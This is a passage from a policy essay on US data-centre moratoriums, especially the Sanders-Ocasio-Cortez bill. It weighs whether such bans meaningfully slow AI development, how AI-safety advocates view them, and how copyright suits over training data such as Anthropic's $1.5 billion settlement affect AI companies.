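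The bill would stop construction of sites that companies use to develop AI models at scale, and of other sites that exceed both 20 megawatts and a threshold for computing power per rack. It would also limit exports of computing equipment to countries without comparable AI laws. Nat Purser, a policy advocate, writes in Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy* that to lift the moratorium, Congress would have to require government review of AI products before release, prevent job losses, protect households from higher electricity bills, let communities veto data centres, end data centre subsidies, and require union labour.

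Only the first of these conditions has much to do with extinction. If researchers solved alignment, the moratorium would continue until Congress also agreed on union labour. If Congress passed all six laws but the review system was weak, construction would resume while the danger remained. A version of Barnett's objection applies here, because the terms reflect what the coalition's members want rather than how dangerous AI is.

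Critics also doubt the sponsors' reasons. Omaar (2026), in *The Sanders-AOC Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Add Up*, argues that the sponsors started with the moratorium and then looked for anxieties to justify it. Purser thinks Sanders sincerely fears AI but notes that one of his public statements put electricity and the environment first, jobs second and safety last. A reader replied that the bill itself opens with quotations about job losses and extinction. Sanders has said publicly that he wants to slow AI, so it is hard to accuse him of using a pretext.

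When Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez introduced the bill, most legislators in both parties rejected it. Senator John Fetterman, a Democrat, said he would not help hand China the lead in AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawmakers push a bill to impose an AI data center moratorium* (2026). Support has since grown. After Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, a group of current and incoming House members urged colleagues to pass the bill, according to Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026). Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, has also called for a national moratorium. Unions have joined for their own reasons. The AAUP, which represents university professors, backs the bill partly because it objects to universities signing expensive contracts with AI firms. The nurses' union National Nurses United also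 supports it.

### What people in AI safety did

People who fear that AI could cause human extinction disagree about whether to join the campaigns against data centres. Brad Carson of Public First Action, which supports stricter AI rules, called the Sanders bill a "plan B" in comments to The Philadelphia Inquirer. There is little public record of what other AI-safety organisations decided, so some may have joined. Individual writers have explained their views in more detail.

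*Sanders's data center moratorium is risky strategy for AI*, a LessWrong post from March 2026, advised against supporting the bill. It argued that existing data centres would keep running and companies would spend their money on using them better, so even a year's freeze might delay the most capable AI by only months. Its larger objection was that voters would come to associate AI safety with weak environmental arguments and left-wing politics, making it harder to pass a law aimed at the dangers of AI. According to the post, the best outcome was for the bill to make a pause seem thinkable and then fail.

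A reader of Purser's essay thought the bill was also useful for introducing people who worry about jobs or the environment to the larger risks of AI. They may listen because the bill takes their own concerns seriously. *Why not take the AI fight to the ground* goes further by suggesting that clauses about AI models be added to local bans. A county could pass a ban on releasing untested models there, even if it had no legal power to do so, because the court case would make people ask what an untested model is. A commenter objected that moving a data centre away helps its neighbours but not people who fear extinction, who may be worse off if it moves beyond the reach of local law.

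Masley considers the backlash neutral to somewhat harmful for AI safety. If one candidate wants strict rules on dangerous models and another wants to ban data centres, he expects voters to think the second is tougher on AI companies. He worries that a politician who has won a moratorium may then see no need for a second AI law. He also fears that exaggerated claims about AI's energy and water use persuade people that AI is wasteful and useless, so they never consider that it might be powerful.

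He cites polling in which very few opponents of data centres gave a reason related to AI safety. The CBS News exit poll from the November election found that voters who think AI will do more harm than good oppose having a data centre nearby, while those who think it will help are more open to one. The two results are compatible, because someone who dislikes AI for any reason will be less willing to pay more for electricity because of it, even if they have never thought about extinction.

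The fear that the issue would divide the parties has only partly come true. Most self-identified Republicans in the exit poll also opposed a data centre in their area, and Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* finds opposition across state and party lines. But Democrats lead the push for a national moratorium, and in Arizona the incoming Republican leader in the state Senate has dismissed their efforts as moot.

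### Whether the pauses slow AI or move it

Nobody has measured a slowdown in AI development from these restrictions, and several projects have moved or gone ahead anyway. The AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* warns that developers respond to local bans by moving to neighbouring areas, citing a Memphis project that moved across the state line. It concludes that the ban should be national. The Manhattan Institute's *Expect More Data Center Moratoriums — and Slower Growth*, which is much less sympathetic to bans, agrees that if one state refuses data centres, another will build them.

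*The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important* (2026) argues that campaigns succeed mostly against early, speculative proposals that might never have been built anyway. In Saline Township, Michigan, a community of 3,000 people, officials rejected a data centre for OpenAI and Oracle, but the developers sued and obtained a settlement that let them build it.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan estimates that if a state banned data centres for a year, it would delay AI progress by about 5 to 10 hours, according to Masley. A simple calculation gives a similar result for a small state. Suppose the country's computing power doubles every year, as in the overhang example above, and a state blocks a share *s* of one year's new capacity. The country ends the year with 2 − *s* times its original computing power instead of twice as much, which puts it behind by

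log₂[2 / (2 − *s*)] years.

The table shows the delay if companies build none of the blocked capacity elsewhere, and if they build nine-tenths of it elsewhere.

| State's share of new capacity | Nothing moves | Nine-tenths moves |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 6 hours | 38 minutes |
| 1% | 2.6 days | 6 hours |
| 10% | 27 days | 2.6 days |
| 20% | 55 days | 5 days |

Narayanan's figure therefore fits a state that would have received about a thousandth of the new capacity. A long pause in Texas could delay computing power much more, because Texas has a larger share and rejected projects would have fewer places to go. AI itself would be delayed less than computing power, because researchers would keep improving their methods.

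The bans could also delay the wrong data centres. Masley says that companies train their most advanced models at perhaps a dozen sites, often far from towns, and that he knows of no ban that has stopped such a site. Most rejected data centres would have run finished models for customers. If so, the bans make AI slower and more expensive for the public while the training that worries him continues. The bans could still slow training, since a company short of computing power can shift some of it between customers and training. But a company racing towards AGI would probably protect its training runs.

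Masley says he could be badly wrong if the backlash leads to a national moratorium with strict export controls, which he thinks might be good policy. The Sanders bill includes a version of both. The strongest reason to join the local campaigns is therefore that they may build support for a national limit, since on their own they delay AI by only hours or days.

### Copyright suits over training data

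Copyright has so far cost AI companies money without taking away much of their data. In June 2025 a federal judge in California ruled that Anthropic could legally train its models on books it had bought, but not keep a library of pirated ones. That September, the same month it raised $13 billion from investors, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case, about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. The settlement required it to delete the pirated files but not to withdraw any model.

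Other rulings have been mixed. Two days after the Anthropic ruling, another judge in the same court found for Meta because the authors suing it had not shown that its models hurt their sales, though he thought plaintiffs with better evidence might win many similar cases. In November 2025, a court in Munich ruled that OpenAI had infringed copyright in song lyrics that its models had memorised. In London the same month, Getty Images lost most of its case against the image-generation company Stability AI.

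The clearest example of a lawsuit stopping a company is the one Thomson Reuters brought against Ross Intelligence, a start-up competitor that had trained a legal search tool on its material. Ross, which was never trying to build AGI, closed in 2021 because it could not afford to keep fighting the case, four years before a judge rejected its main defence.

The model Barnett described, trained on text from before 1930, has therefore not appeared, and companies can still buy books and scan them. His concern about alignment research could come true in a milder form. The $3,000 per book settled a piracy claim and was not a licence fee, but if courts or legislators set licence fees near that level, a small institute training a model on 10,000 books would owe about $30 million. Most alignment researchers could not pay that, although Anthropic could from what it raised in a single month.
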